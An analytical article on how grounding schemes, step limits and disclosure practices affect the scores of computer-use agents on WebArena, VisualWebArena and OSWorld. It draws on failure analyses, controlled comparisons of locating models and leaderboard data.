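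The settings don't match the benchmarks either. WebArena's baseline agent receives no screenshot, while the tree agent in the tests by Guan and colleagues does. OSWorld's SoM agent can fall back on coordinates, while the one in *MAG* can't. Both 2026 studies ran entirely in a browser, so they provide no direct evidence about LibreOffice or GIMP. Measuring how much the scheme affects a particular model's performance on WebArena or OSWorld requires running that model there under both schemes with the same observation.

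## Failure analyses and tests of the locating step

An agent that fails to put a tablecloth in the cart may have misread the request, or it may have chosen the right button but clicked beside it. Both errors lower the success rate equally, so to distinguish them, researchers have read the logs of failed runs, given agents the positions they need, and replaced the part of the agent that locates the target.

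### Misplaced clicks in 550 failed runs

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed OSWorld runs and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, making these the most common error. The comments in the models' Python code often described detailed and correct steps, but the coordinates were wrong. Xie and colleagues conclude that the agents planned well but executed badly.

A missed click often led to further errors. Some agents kept adjusting the position and missing until they ran out of steps. Others clicked the wrong thing, which opened a pop-up or an unrelated program, and then couldn't get back.

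The 75% is a share of failed runs, so we can't use it to work out how often a click misses. The sample also pools runs from different input settings, so the count mixes agents that used marks with agents that had to estimate every position.

Xie and colleagues also give no matching figure for successful runs, which is a bigger gap. An agent that misses one click in ten will miss at least once in 79% of its 15-click runs, even if it recovers every time. If successful runs contained misses almost as often as failed ones, the 75% would be little help in explaining why agents fail. Even a large difference would need careful interpretation, because hard tasks take more clicks and also fail more often for other reasons.

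An error present in a run is decisive if the run would have succeeded without it. Suppose an agent misses a toolbar button, closes the menu it opened by mistake, clicks the button on the second try, and then saves the file under the wrong name. Only the wrong name is decisive, because the agent recovered from the missed click. On OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks, an agent that keeps trying will fail however accurately it clicks.

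Sorting errors into categories also takes judgement. Xie and colleagues say that an agent asked to make a picture less bright in GIMP didn't know which menu to use and tried things at random. In one of their logs of a brightness task, the agent opened the right menu but guessed the wrong position for the entry. A reviewer could call that missing knowledge or an inaccurate click. In other tasks, Claude 3 Opus mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C and thought that double-clicking a file would select it. Xie and colleagues describe both mistakes as poor grounding, although only the first involves locating a target.

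Researchers could test directly whether a miss was decisive, because OSWorld runs in virtual machines whose state they can save and restore. They would return to the moment before the miss, make the correct click on the agent's behalf and let it carry on. Since the model's answers are partly random, they would have to repeat this several times, and also repeat it with the original miss left in. The effect of the miss is then

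P(success | correct click) − P(success | original miss),

with both probabilities measured from the same saved state. If the agent finishes the task in six of ten continuations with the correct click and in one of ten with the miss, the miss lowered its chances by about 50 percentage points. Xie and colleagues report no such test. It would also have a blind spot: if a run contains a bad click and a later planning error that would each have ruined it, correcting the click alone rescues nothing.

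Much newer models still make pointing errors. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on nearly 200 work, web and game tasks in a Windows virtual machine. After failures caused by the virtual machine or the mouse-control software were excluded, pointing errors were the most important source of failure in the work tasks. Coordinate errors were far more frequent on complex operations such as dragging and drawing than on simple clicks, which fits the low scores for sliders in *ComponentBench*. But the researchers assigned causes by examining failures, so their result has the same weakness as the OSWorld count.

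### One missed button, two outcomes

*SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 tasks in Salesforce, a web-based program companies use to manage their customers. In one task, the agent has to create a queue for support requests and set it to handle "Case" records. The agent selects "Case" in a list of available objects and then clicks an arrow button labelled "Add", which moves the entry to a second list.

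Claude Sonnet 4, working from a screenshot, clicked at (378, 693), which was on the word "Add" instead of the button. When the same model ran in the browser-use framework, which provides a marked screenshot and a text list, it only had to write `click_element(index=121)`, and it chose the right number.

It is unclear from the log whether this was purely a locating error, as Dai and colleagues present it. Just before the click, Claude wrote that it would select "Case" in the list. It may have aimed at "Case" and missed by a wide margin, or meant to click "Add" and described the step badly.

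Either way, the click went into the record of past actions that Claude received at the next step. Claude then assumed it had added "Case" and moved on to the members of the queue. Agent-S2.5, a system that uses GPT-5 for planning and a separate model for pointing, missed the same button. But it checked the screen, noticed that the second list still read "-None-", and eventually clicked the button and finished the task. The miss seems to have been decisive only for Claude, which didn't check its work.

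Recovering can still take several steps. In another run, which had a limit of 50 steps, an agent missed an "Edit" button at step 27 and didn't hit it until step 34.

Claude solved 34.67% of all 300 tasks with browser-use and 27.00% with coordinates, a difference of 23 tasks, or about two standard errors. But the browser-use agent had other advantages, since it could read the text list, choose a dropdown option by name, and follow built-in instructions to check whether its last step had worked.

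Dai and colleagues then gave the agents written demonstrations of the same or similar tasks. Claude's score rose to 47.69% with coordinates and 46.15% with browser-use, so the gap disappeared. These percentages fit 124 and 120 tasks out of 260, so this test may have left some tasks out. The demonstrations name the buttons to press but not their positions, so they should help with planning much more than with aiming. Written instructions would hardly have removed the coordinate agent's deficit if misses had caused most of it. They may also have helped a little with aiming, since a model that knows a button's exact name can look for it on the screen.

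Dai and colleagues warn that SoM is "not the ultimate solution". The standard version of browser-use didn't detect the "Add" button, so an agent that had to choose a number couldn't have completed the task. Claude could choose 121 only because the researchers had extensively rewritten the software that finds elements, and they say the browser-use agents would have done significantly worse without this work. A similar rewrite might be necessary for other websites.

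They also had people carry out the tasks using numbered elements and nearly the same basic commands as the browser-use agents. If an agent fails a task that a person completed this way, a missing mark isn't the reason, provided the page showed the same marks in both cases.

### Giving the agent the positions

Supplying the correct positions and seeing how many more tasks the agent completes is a stronger test than counting misses. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *D-GARA* on Android phones, with 152 tasks in shopping, social media, map and travel apps. Android can export the current screen as an XML file that lists the elements and their positions, much like an accessibility tree.

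Chen and colleagues tested agents in two settings, each with and without interruptions such as low-battery warnings and permission requests. In the first setting, the agents chose an action from the screenshot and got the coordinates from the XML. In the second, they had only the screenshot and had to work out the coordinates themselves.

| Agent | Interruptions | Screenshot and XML | Screenshot only | Change in points |
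|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 80.26% | 45.33% | −34.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 68.42% | 41.33% | −27.09 |
| AgentCPM-GUI | No | 59.87% | 56.58% | −3.29 |
| AgentCPM-GUI | Yes | 26.97% | 19.74% | −7.23 |

Chen and colleagues describe the drop in Gemini's success rate as "almost 35%", meaning percentage points. The relative drop was about 44%.

The scores may not cover the same tasks. A success rate of 80.26% is 122 tasks out of 152, but no whole number of tasks out of 152 gives the screenshot-only run's 45.33%. That rate would fit 68 out of 150, and two missing tasks would make little difference. It would also fit 34 out of 75, which would mean that about half the tasks were missing from that run.

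Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents could choose the right action but couldn't locate its target. This is probably largely right for Gemini, because its results changed when the test changed the source of the coordinates. But they don't explain how an action was matched to an entry in the XML. If the model was given the file itself, its input also included the names of icon-only buttons, which would help it choose what to press. Part of Gemini's loss could also come from a unit error, which is one possible explanation for its low coordinate score in *MAG*.

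AgentCPM-GUI, a much smaller model trained to operate phones, completed only five fewer tasks without the XML when there were no interruptions. Interruptions lowered its score by 32.9 points even with the XML, ten times as much as removing the coordinates did. For Gemini, removing the coordinates lowered the score about three times as much as the interruptions did. Locating was therefore Gemini's main weakness but a minor one for AgentCPM-GUI on the same set of apps. Neither figure would apply directly to OSWorld, where the targets include spreadsheet cells and the borders between columns.

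### Replacing only the model that points

Many OSWorld agents consist of two models. A planner looks at the screen and writes an instruction such as "click the Save button", and a locating model turns the instruction and the screenshot into coordinates. Researchers can therefore replace the locating model while keeping the same planner.

In *GTA1*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) have the planner propose several actions at each step. A judge, which can be the same model as the planner, picks one, and the locating model supplies the position if the action needs one. They trained the locating model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the predicted point falls inside the target's bounding box and 0 otherwise. Earlier models had mostly learned to predict the box's exact centre.

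In *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built GUI-Cursor, a locating model that can correct itself before it clicks. The model places a virtual cursor on the screenshot, checks the cursor's position, and moves it until the model predicts that the cursor is on the target. Training penalised the model for stopping outside the target and for returning to a position it had already tried.

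Zhao and colleagues combined GUI-Cursor with GTA1's planning method, which is based on OpenAI's o3. The table also shows each locating model's click accuracy in two tests that use fixed screenshots.

| Locating model | OSWorld-G, fixed screenshots | ScreenSpot-Pro, fixed screenshots | OSWorld tasks with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 67.7% | 50.1% | 53.1% (100 steps) |
| GUI-Cursor-7B, built on UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 65.6% | 58.1% | 55.2% (50 steps) |
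| GUI-Cursor-7B, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.0% | 56.5% | 57.1% (50 steps) |

The best GUI-Cursor agent leads GTA1-7B by 4.0 points, or about 15 tasks, with half as many steps. But GTA1-7B is built on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and the GUI-Cursor agent built on the same model leads by only 2.1 points. The step limit also seems to count only desktop actions, not the cursor's trial moves, so 50 steps may understate the computation involved.

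The agents may also have faced different versions of the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues write only "OSWorld", while Yang, Li and colleagues tested both the original tasks and the repaired ones in OSWorld-Verified. Yang, Li and colleagues report 45.2% on the original tasks for GTA1-7B with o3 and 100 steps, so the 53.1% probably comes from OSWorld-Verified. Zhao and colleagues appear to have taken the 53.1% from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the agent. If so, a difference in tasks or in the o3 service could account for a gap of four points.

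Another reason for caution is that the GUI-Cursor model with the highest agent score has the lowest accuracy on the fixed screenshots of OSWorld-G, almost ten points below GTA1-7B. An agent can retry after a miss, which a fixed test doesn't allow, and it may rarely need to click the kinds of target on which the models differ.

Zhao and colleagues also list o3 alone at 23.0% with 100 steps. The GTA1 agent scores 30 points higher, but its locating model can't be credited with the whole improvement, because the agent also uses a judge to choose among several proposals.

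Zhang and colleagues also swapped locating models under a newer planner, GPT-5.4, and obtained OSWorld scores between 37.7% and 44.1% with four models. The 6.4-point range amounts to about 23 tasks if they ran all of the roughly 360. Better scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests single clicks on small targets in professional software, did not lead to better scores on OSWorld. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such tests partly measure how well a model knows particular programs, and that they leave out the dragging and drawing that real tasks require.

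*BiGrounder* (2026) used GPT-4o, a much older planner, and gave every locating model the same number of interactions. Its own 4B model did best, with gains that the paper calls "modest but consistent". Across repeated OSWorld runs, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 for this model and 0.8 for a competitor, apparently in percentage points. If agents with o3 vary as little, a gap of four points is too large to be due to chance, and the doubts about the benchmark version matter more than chance.

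*PACT* (2026) instead trained a single model to keep its correct plans and repair the actions that didn't match them. The model solved 163 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, against 151, 152 and 157 for three versions trained differently. This is weaker evidence about the locating step, because a faulty action can also be a click where the agent should have typed, and further training may change how the model plans.

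Swapping one locating model for another shows how much the swap helps a particular planner, but not how many failures come from missed targets, because both models may miss the same ones. To measure that, researchers would need a locator that never misses, such as a person who clicks wherever the planner asks. Even then, some wrong clicks would come from ambiguous instructions. If the planner writes "click Edit" on a page with two "Edit" buttons, the person may choose the wrong one.

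### Choosing the wrong entry

An agent that answers with an element ID can still name the wrong element. In the sample Salesforce listing that Dai and colleagues print, entries 16, 18 and 20 read only "Expand", while entry 17 is "Setup Home" and entry 19 is "Service Setup Assistant". To open the Service Setup Assistant menu, an agent has to choose between 18 and 20, and the text doesn't show which is correct. The marked screenshot could show this, but a text-only agent such as WebArena's baseline doesn't have one.

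An agent that outputs element ID 18 when its plan called for 20 has made a locating error, just like an agent that clicks beside a button. But the harness clicks the exact centre of button 18, so a reviewer looking for misplaced clicks will find nothing wrong and may blame the plan. Failure analyses are therefore likely to find more locating errors with coordinates than with IDs, partly because misplaced clicks are easier to see.

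A fairer count of locating errors would compare the agent's stated intention with the element it selected. If the agent writes "open Service Setup Assistant" and then selects the arrow for "Setup Home", the error is in the locating step. This comparison depends on the agent describing its intentions accurately, which Claude may not have done when it wrote about selecting "Case".

A model may also repeat an outdated number, or the page may shift after the model has given the right one, and the two errors can look identical in a log. To distinguish them, a reviewer needs the list the model received and a record of the page at the moment of the click. Counting rejected IDs misses some of these errors, because the harness accepts an old number that now belongs to another element.

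An agent can also choose the right target but act on outdated information. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the term, apparently because its record of past actions already included that step. The task failed even though GPT-4o clicked the right button, so neither an element ID nor more accurate clicking would have prevented the failure.

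None of these studies counts how often agents confuse similar entries or use outdated numbers. Researchers could measure the effect of similar entries by running an agent twice on the same tasks with the same IDs and available actions, once with the original listing and once with clearer labels such as "Expand Service Setup Assistant". If the agent completed more tasks with the clearer labels, that would suggest ambiguous entries had caused some of its failures, although the added words might also have helped it plan.

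## What scores under different schemes can be compared for

Leaderboards rank agents that differ in their models, tools and step limits as well as their grounding schemes. Teams also choose their own schemes, and a team whose model locates click targets accurately has more reason to choose coordinates. A published score therefore measures the whole system's performance, and is usually much weaker evidence of how the grounding scheme contributed.

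### Leading scores on WebArena and VisualWebArena

The highest WebArena score in the table comes from Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks*, which collects results from other sources. Steel.dev's *WebArena* leaderboard (2026), another third-party tracker, ranked the agent WebTactix first in late May 2026. Details for two entries come from their own papers, *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *WebOperator* (2025). The VisualWebArena scores come from *WebChallenger* (2026), which presents a web agent that reportedly beats other open-model agents on both benchmarks.

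"Not stated" means that these sources don't give the detail alongside the score. A system's own documentation may do so.

| System and model | Score | Observation | Target | Other help or tools | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WebArena** | | | | | |
| cotomi Act (+TTS) | 75.7% | Not stated | Not stated | Hints, apparently on answer format | Not stated |
| WebTactix, DeepSeek v3.2 | 74.3% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
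| OpAgent, Gemini 3 Pro and a Qwen2.5-VL-72B locating model | 71.6% | Screenshot | Coordinates | Tips for each site | Has one, number not stated |
| ColorBrowserAgent, GPT-5 | 71.2% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI Operator | 58.1% | Not stated | Not stated | Site hints | Not stated |
| WebOperator, GPT-4o | 54.6% | Not stated | Not stated | Tree search | Search budget of 20 |
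| Original baseline, GPT-4 (2023) | 14.41% | Accessibility tree | Element ID | None | 30 |
| **VisualWebArena** | | | | | |
| Mobile-Agent-v3.5, Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.6% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Agent-as-Annotators, Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

We can't credit coordinates alone for the difference between 14% with element IDs and 72% with coordinates on WebArena, because OpAgent, which scored the 72%, also has a model three years newer than the one behind the 14%, a second model that checks its work, and tips that people wrote for each website.

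OpAgent's score comes from the 581 successful runs that *MAG* later replayed, so an agent that points at a screenshot can complete at least that many tasks. We can conclude this without comparing OpAgent's score to any other.

The gaps near the top are too small to support a ranking. WebTactix solved 594 tasks, 13 more than OpAgent, a difference of about 0.7 standard errors by the same rough calculation as before. ColorBrowserAgent solved about three fewer than OpAgent.

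ColorBrowserAgent and OpAgent reached nearly the same total, but their scores on individual sites differed widely. Guo and colleagues list ColorBrowserAgent at 72.9% on the shopping site and OpAgent at 59.2%, a difference of about 26 tasks. OpAgent made up most of that difference on GitLab, where it led by 75.9% to 65.7%, and on the map, where it led by 71.4% to 55.9%. Coordinates let an agent click any street corner, which might explain the lead on the map, but only seven of the unmarked targets in *MAG* were on that site. Better tips or better planning could explain the lead just as well.

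OpenAI's Operator runs on the company's computer-using agent. Neither tracker records what input the agent received on WebArena or how it specified its targets. The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard lists it as `computer-use-preview`, with no accessibility tree and no coding actions. OSWorld's own marks are generated from that tree, so on OSWorld the agent most likely gave coordinates from screenshots. It probably did the same on WebArena, in which case it used coordinates just as OpAgent did, and scored 13.5 points lower.

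### OSWorld-Verified and its disclosure rules

The OSWorld-Verified figures come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of 7 August 2026.

| System and model | Score | Accessibility tree | Target | Coding actions | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | No | Not stated | Yes | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | No | Not stated | No | 100 |
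| Pointer Agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | No | Not stated | Yes | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | No | Not stated | No | 100 |
| Agent S3, GPT-5, ten attempts | 69.9% | No | Not stated | Yes | 100 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 31.3% | No | Not stated | No | 50 |

The board also lists how many runs each score is based on and whether the system made several attempts per task, but it has no column for the target argument. An agent with a "No" under accessibility tree probably uses coordinates, but it could instead choose among marks that another program has drawn by analyzing the screenshot, as some of the Windows agents tested by Bonatti and colleagues did.

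A reader can often find this out, because Xie and colleagues require more of entrants than the table shows. To get a verified score, a team normally has the maintainers run its agent. It must also supply a report explaining how the system works and let the maintainers publish the agent's code, though it can keep access to the model private. A "trusted institution" can instead send its monitoring data and logs. Teams may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive if they say so.

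XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains why the maintainers wanted to run agents themselves. Each group had its own environment, and some had changed tasks to get higher scores, which made the results "increasingly opaque and incomparable".

Steel.dev lists a self-reported 86.1% for Qwen3.8 Max on OSWorld-Verified, just above Claude Fable 5's verified score. It also notes that Anthropic revised its harness and replaced an earlier score of 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Steel.dev warns on its page for the original OSWorld that self-reported entries can differ in step limit and operating-system image.

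WebArena's entries are harder to check. Steel.dev prefers results with enough detail to reproduce, but many of its rows come from a community spreadsheet, and it found no other source for DeepSky Agent's 66.9%. Its table has no columns for observation, target or step limit. Names can also mislead, since the publicly available OpAgent-32B model is a later single-model version and, as Steel.dev points out, not the system that scored 71.6%.

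### Is a step always a step?

Zhou and colleagues write that WebArena can let agents choose elements in different ways "without compromising fair comparison metrics such as step count". This is true of the step count itself within their harness, where `click [1582]` and `click(640, 412)` each count as one step. Two agents that finish a task in nine steps have therefore both issued nine commands.

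A step limit can turn extra steps into failures, so the gap between two agents' scores can depend on the limit. Suppose a task needs 20 clicks, and a coordinate agent misses one click in ten and spends two extra steps recovering from each miss. An ID agent that never misses finishes in 20 steps. With a limit of 30 steps, the coordinate agent finishes 99% of the time. With a limit of 22, it fails if it misses more than once, so it finishes only 39% of the time.

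That may be what a researcher wants to measure, since slow agents cost more. But a success rate at one limit doesn't tell us whether the slower agent was lost or just needed a few more clicks. The OSWorld-Verified board has several systems at more than one limit:

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
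| Jedi-7B with o3 | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| o3 alone | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gains 20 points from the longer step limit, and OpenAI's agent gains about five. With o3 as planner for both, Jedi-7B, a locating model, leads Agent S2.5 by 3.4 points at 15 steps but trails it by 5.0 at 100. Most of these results come from single runs, and each gap is under one and a half standard errors, so the reversal may be due to chance. Even so, comparing Jedi at 100 steps with Agent S2.5 at 15 would be worthless, and readers can easily make that kind of comparison when a leaderboard omits the step limit.

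What counts as a step also differs between harnesses. An OSWorld agent can put several mouse actions into one response. *WebOperator* limits its search to 20 steps, some of which explore alternatives it may abandon. In each OpAgent step, one model plans, another finds the position, and a third call checks the result.

Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which covers the successor to OSWorld with longer tasks, lists whether each agent could send its actions in batches. At 150 steps, GPT-5.5 has a partial-credit score of 46.7% with batches, and Claude Opus 4.7 has 20.3% with the standard tool. The models differ too, so these scores don't show how much of the gap comes from batching, but the 150-step limit didn't allow both agents the same number of actions.

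The claim by Zhou and colleagues holds for counting commands inside WebArena, but it doesn't extend to success rates under a tight limit or to step counts from different harnesses.

### Differences that can hide a scheme effect

Several changes unrelated to how a model indicates where to click affect scores as much as changing the scheme did for some models in the controlled tests.

One sentence in the prompt can change a score. Steel.dev lists the 2023 GPT-4 agent at 14.9% on WebArena, and at 11.7% when the prompt said that some tasks might be impossible. The difference is 26 tasks, or almost two standard errors.

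Extra attempts at each task raise scores more. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averages 62.6% on OSWorld-Verified over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. When it makes ten attempts at each task and selects one, it scores 69.9%. With Claude Opus 4.5, the same method raises its score from 66.0% to 72.6%.

Guo and colleagues also report 38.1% on WebArena for a single trained model without OpAgent's other parts. That figure is a pass@5, which normally counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. They list it beside other agents' scores without giving the number of attempts for those scores. The model beat its untrained version by 10.7 points with five attempts and by 8.1 with one.

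Access to the program behind the screen can matter even more. *StateAct* has agents read a program's state before they use pixels. According to the announcement, this approach raised one 31-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 66.9% to 81.1%. The model was the same, so the 14-point gain comes from the change of system, but that change affects what the agent reads and perhaps also how it acts.

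By contrast, a small model called AutoGLM-OS scored 47.3% with the accessibility tree at 50 steps, and a version from a month later scored 48.0% without it. Retraining may have made up for the missing tree, or the tree may never have helped much. Both versions also had coding actions, which could have reduced their need for the tree.

Giving agents the same step limit doesn't isolate any one of these factors. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer web benchmark, every agent gets 50 steps. Two coding systems, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, both reach 62.3%. The best agents in a more conventional web harness reach 30.3%, but they run on different models.

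A leaderboard can support narrower comparisons when two entries share most of their parts. Jedi-7B, the locating model, scores 51.0% with o3 as its planner and 29.3% with GPT-4o, both at 100 steps. The change of planner should account for nearly all of the 21.7-point gap. Some of the gap could come from how the planner words its instructions, since a clearer description makes a button easier to find.

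### What the benchmarks should test

The benchmarks' designers disagree about whether pointing should count. Koh and colleagues said they used IDs partly because many models lacked training in fine pointing. That reason is much weaker now that models without an accessibility tree score above 80% on OSWorld-Verified. They also wanted to focus on reasoning, which still makes sense. When a researcher wants to test whether a model understands a request to buy the red tablecloth, a missed click on the button is not useful evidence.

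Xie and colleagues want an agent to see the screen as a person does and to have the same mouse and keyboard actions. They also name more accurate coordinates as a goal for future work. By that standard, an agent that plans perfectly but misses the button has failed at computer use.

Guo and colleagues have a different objection to page structure. They call text from the page's HTML or DOM "inherently fragile" because modern sites contain a lot of hidden and redundant code that changes often, while the visual layout is steadier. This is a good argument about the live web, but it has less force on WebArena, whose sites are fixed copies with the same underlying code on every run. Their main experiments don't include a version of OpAgent that reads the tree, so its score doesn't test the argument.

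OpAgent also used page structure during development. To train a single model for the web, Guo and colleagues rewarded or penalised each step partly by checking whether the click fell inside the box of an interactive element in the browser's accessibility tree. If that structure was fragile, this training signal would have been less reliable too.

*StateAct* argues nearly the reverse, that computer use "was never only about vision" and that an agent should use the program's state where it can. Its results suggest that restricting an agent to pixels may lower its performance, and that many users have no reason to impose this restriction.

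Much of this disagreement is about where the agent will work. A company that wants an agent for its own web-based invoicing system can give it the page structure and label the buttons properly, so a score that includes missed clicks understates what the agent can do there. A support worker who controls customers' computers through a remote-desktop window has only a picture of the screen, so a score obtained with element IDs overstates what the agent can do in that job. A benchmark could serve both by running each model with coordinates and with element IDs, which would also show how much of a low score comes from missed clicks.

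### Two ways to score 57%

A simple model shows what a single score can conceal. Let R be the share of tasks that are reachable under a scheme, P the chance that the agent plans a reachable task correctly, L the chance that it locates one target correctly, and n the number of steps that need a target. Then

score = R × P × Lⁿ.

Suppose an ID agent can reach 95% of the tasks, plans 65% of them correctly and picks the right element 99% of the time. A coordinate agent can reach all of them, plans 79% correctly and hits 96% of its targets. With eight targeted steps per task:

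ID agent: 0.95 × 0.65 × 0.99⁸ ≈ 57%

Coordinate agent: 1.00 × 0.79 × 0.96⁸ ≈ 57%

These inputs are invented, and the formula assumes that the factors and the steps are independent. The two agents tie even though the coordinate agent is 14 points better at planning. If the coordinate agent located targets as well as the ID agent does, it would score 73%.

The tie also depends on the length of the tasks.

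| Targeted steps | ID agent | Coordinate agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.3% | 67.1% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| 20 | 50.5% | 34.9% |

The same two agents would therefore rank differently on a benchmark of short tasks than on one of long tasks. For the coordinate agent at eight steps, a one-point drop in locating accuracy lowers success by 4.6 points, while a one-point drop in planning accuracy lowers it by 0.7.

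A real agent breaks the assumptions in two ways that change its score. First, it can recover from misses, so L should be the chance that a step eventually succeeds. If the coordinate agent repairs three quarters of its misses, L rises from 0.96 to 0.99 and its score rises from 57% to 73%, as long as the step limit leaves room for the repairs. Second, misses cluster on difficult targets. If the agent always hits the easy targets in half the tasks and hits the harder targets in the other half 92% of the time, its average accuracy is still 96%, but it scores about 60% instead of 57%.

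R, P and L can't be worked out separately from one score, because many combinations produce the same product. But no factor can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as the score. An agent that scores 57% on tasks with eight targeted steps must have an L of at least 93.2%, and one that scores 86% must have an L of at least 98.1%. Higher scores therefore leave less room for missed clicks, at least on tasks that the agent does by clicking, since a terminal command or a correct FAIL on an impossible task needs no target.

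### Judging two scores

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, a study of attacks on web agents, describe an agent by five things:

κ = (M, P, Ω, A, H).

The configuration here consists of the model (M), the prompt (P), what the agent observes (Ω), the set of actions (A), and the limit on the agent's interactions (H). The results are treated as belonging to the whole configuration, and the same list works for comparing agents on WebArena, VisualWebArena and OSWorld. The grounding scheme is one part of A.

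Anyone with two scores can go through the following steps.

1. Check that both agents faced the same tasks and checkers. A WebArena score and an OSWorld score never meet this test. The original OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified don't either, and even the optional Google Drive tasks can matter. An agent that solves 300 of the 361 tasks scores 83.1%, and on all 369 it could score anything from 81.3% to 83.5%.
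2. Check that the scores count the same thing. *OSWorld2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of its tasks and earned 54.8% with partial credit, in the same runs. A score from ten attempts needs another score from ten attempts beside it.
3. Write down M, P, Ω, A and H for each agent, and note every difference. If the step limits differ, look for results at a common limit.
4. Compare the gap with what chance could produce. Repeated runs are the best guide. Without them, the standard-error calculation applied earlier to GPT-4V's VisualWebArena scores gives a rough answer, and a count of the tasks that only one agent solved gives a better one.

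If only the model differs and the gap is clearly larger than chance would explain, we can rank the models under that setup. The ranking may change under another scheme. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5.4 led GPT-5 mini by 35 points with pixels but trailed it slightly with the accessibility tree. If only the target argument differs, the gap measures how changing the scheme affects the model's score on those tasks.

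When systems differ in several parts, their scores can only be used to compare the whole systems. OpAgent's lead over Operator on WebArena is almost six standard errors, which gives a buyer some reason to prefer OpAgent if they need those tasks done and can have similar tips written for each site. The lead isn't evidence for or against using coordinates.

Even neighbouring rows on OSWorld-Verified need careful comparison. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 have the same step limit, and neither uses the accessibility tree or coding actions, but the 2.6-point gap between them is about one standard error, and each has only a single run. Claude Fable 5's 12.7-point lead over Qwen 3.7 Plus is more than four standard errors. The OSWorld code includes separate agent implementations for different model families, so that lead is a comparison of each model combined with its agent code.

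For others to make these judgments, a report has to disclose:

- the exact model versions, their reasoning settings, and which model does the planning and which the locating;
- what the agent sees at each step, including the viewport, the screenshot size and any text listing, and where its marks come from;
- how it names targets, and whether it can fall back on another scheme;
- every other action and tool, including code, terminals and direct web addresses;
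- any hints or worked examples for particular sites;
- what counts as a step, how many actions fit into one, and the limit;
- the version of the benchmark, any tasks left out, and the number of runs and of attempts per task.

If an agent can mix schemes, its results should also include how often it used each one. The label "SoM" would mean little for an OSWorld agent that used raw coordinates for 60% of its clicks.

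The downloadable data on Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page already includes each run's reasoning setting, tool setting, step budget and estimated cost, so a field for the target argument would be a small addition. Full logs would be better, because anyone could then count clicks by scheme, see which misses the agent recovered from, and rescore runs at a lower step limit.
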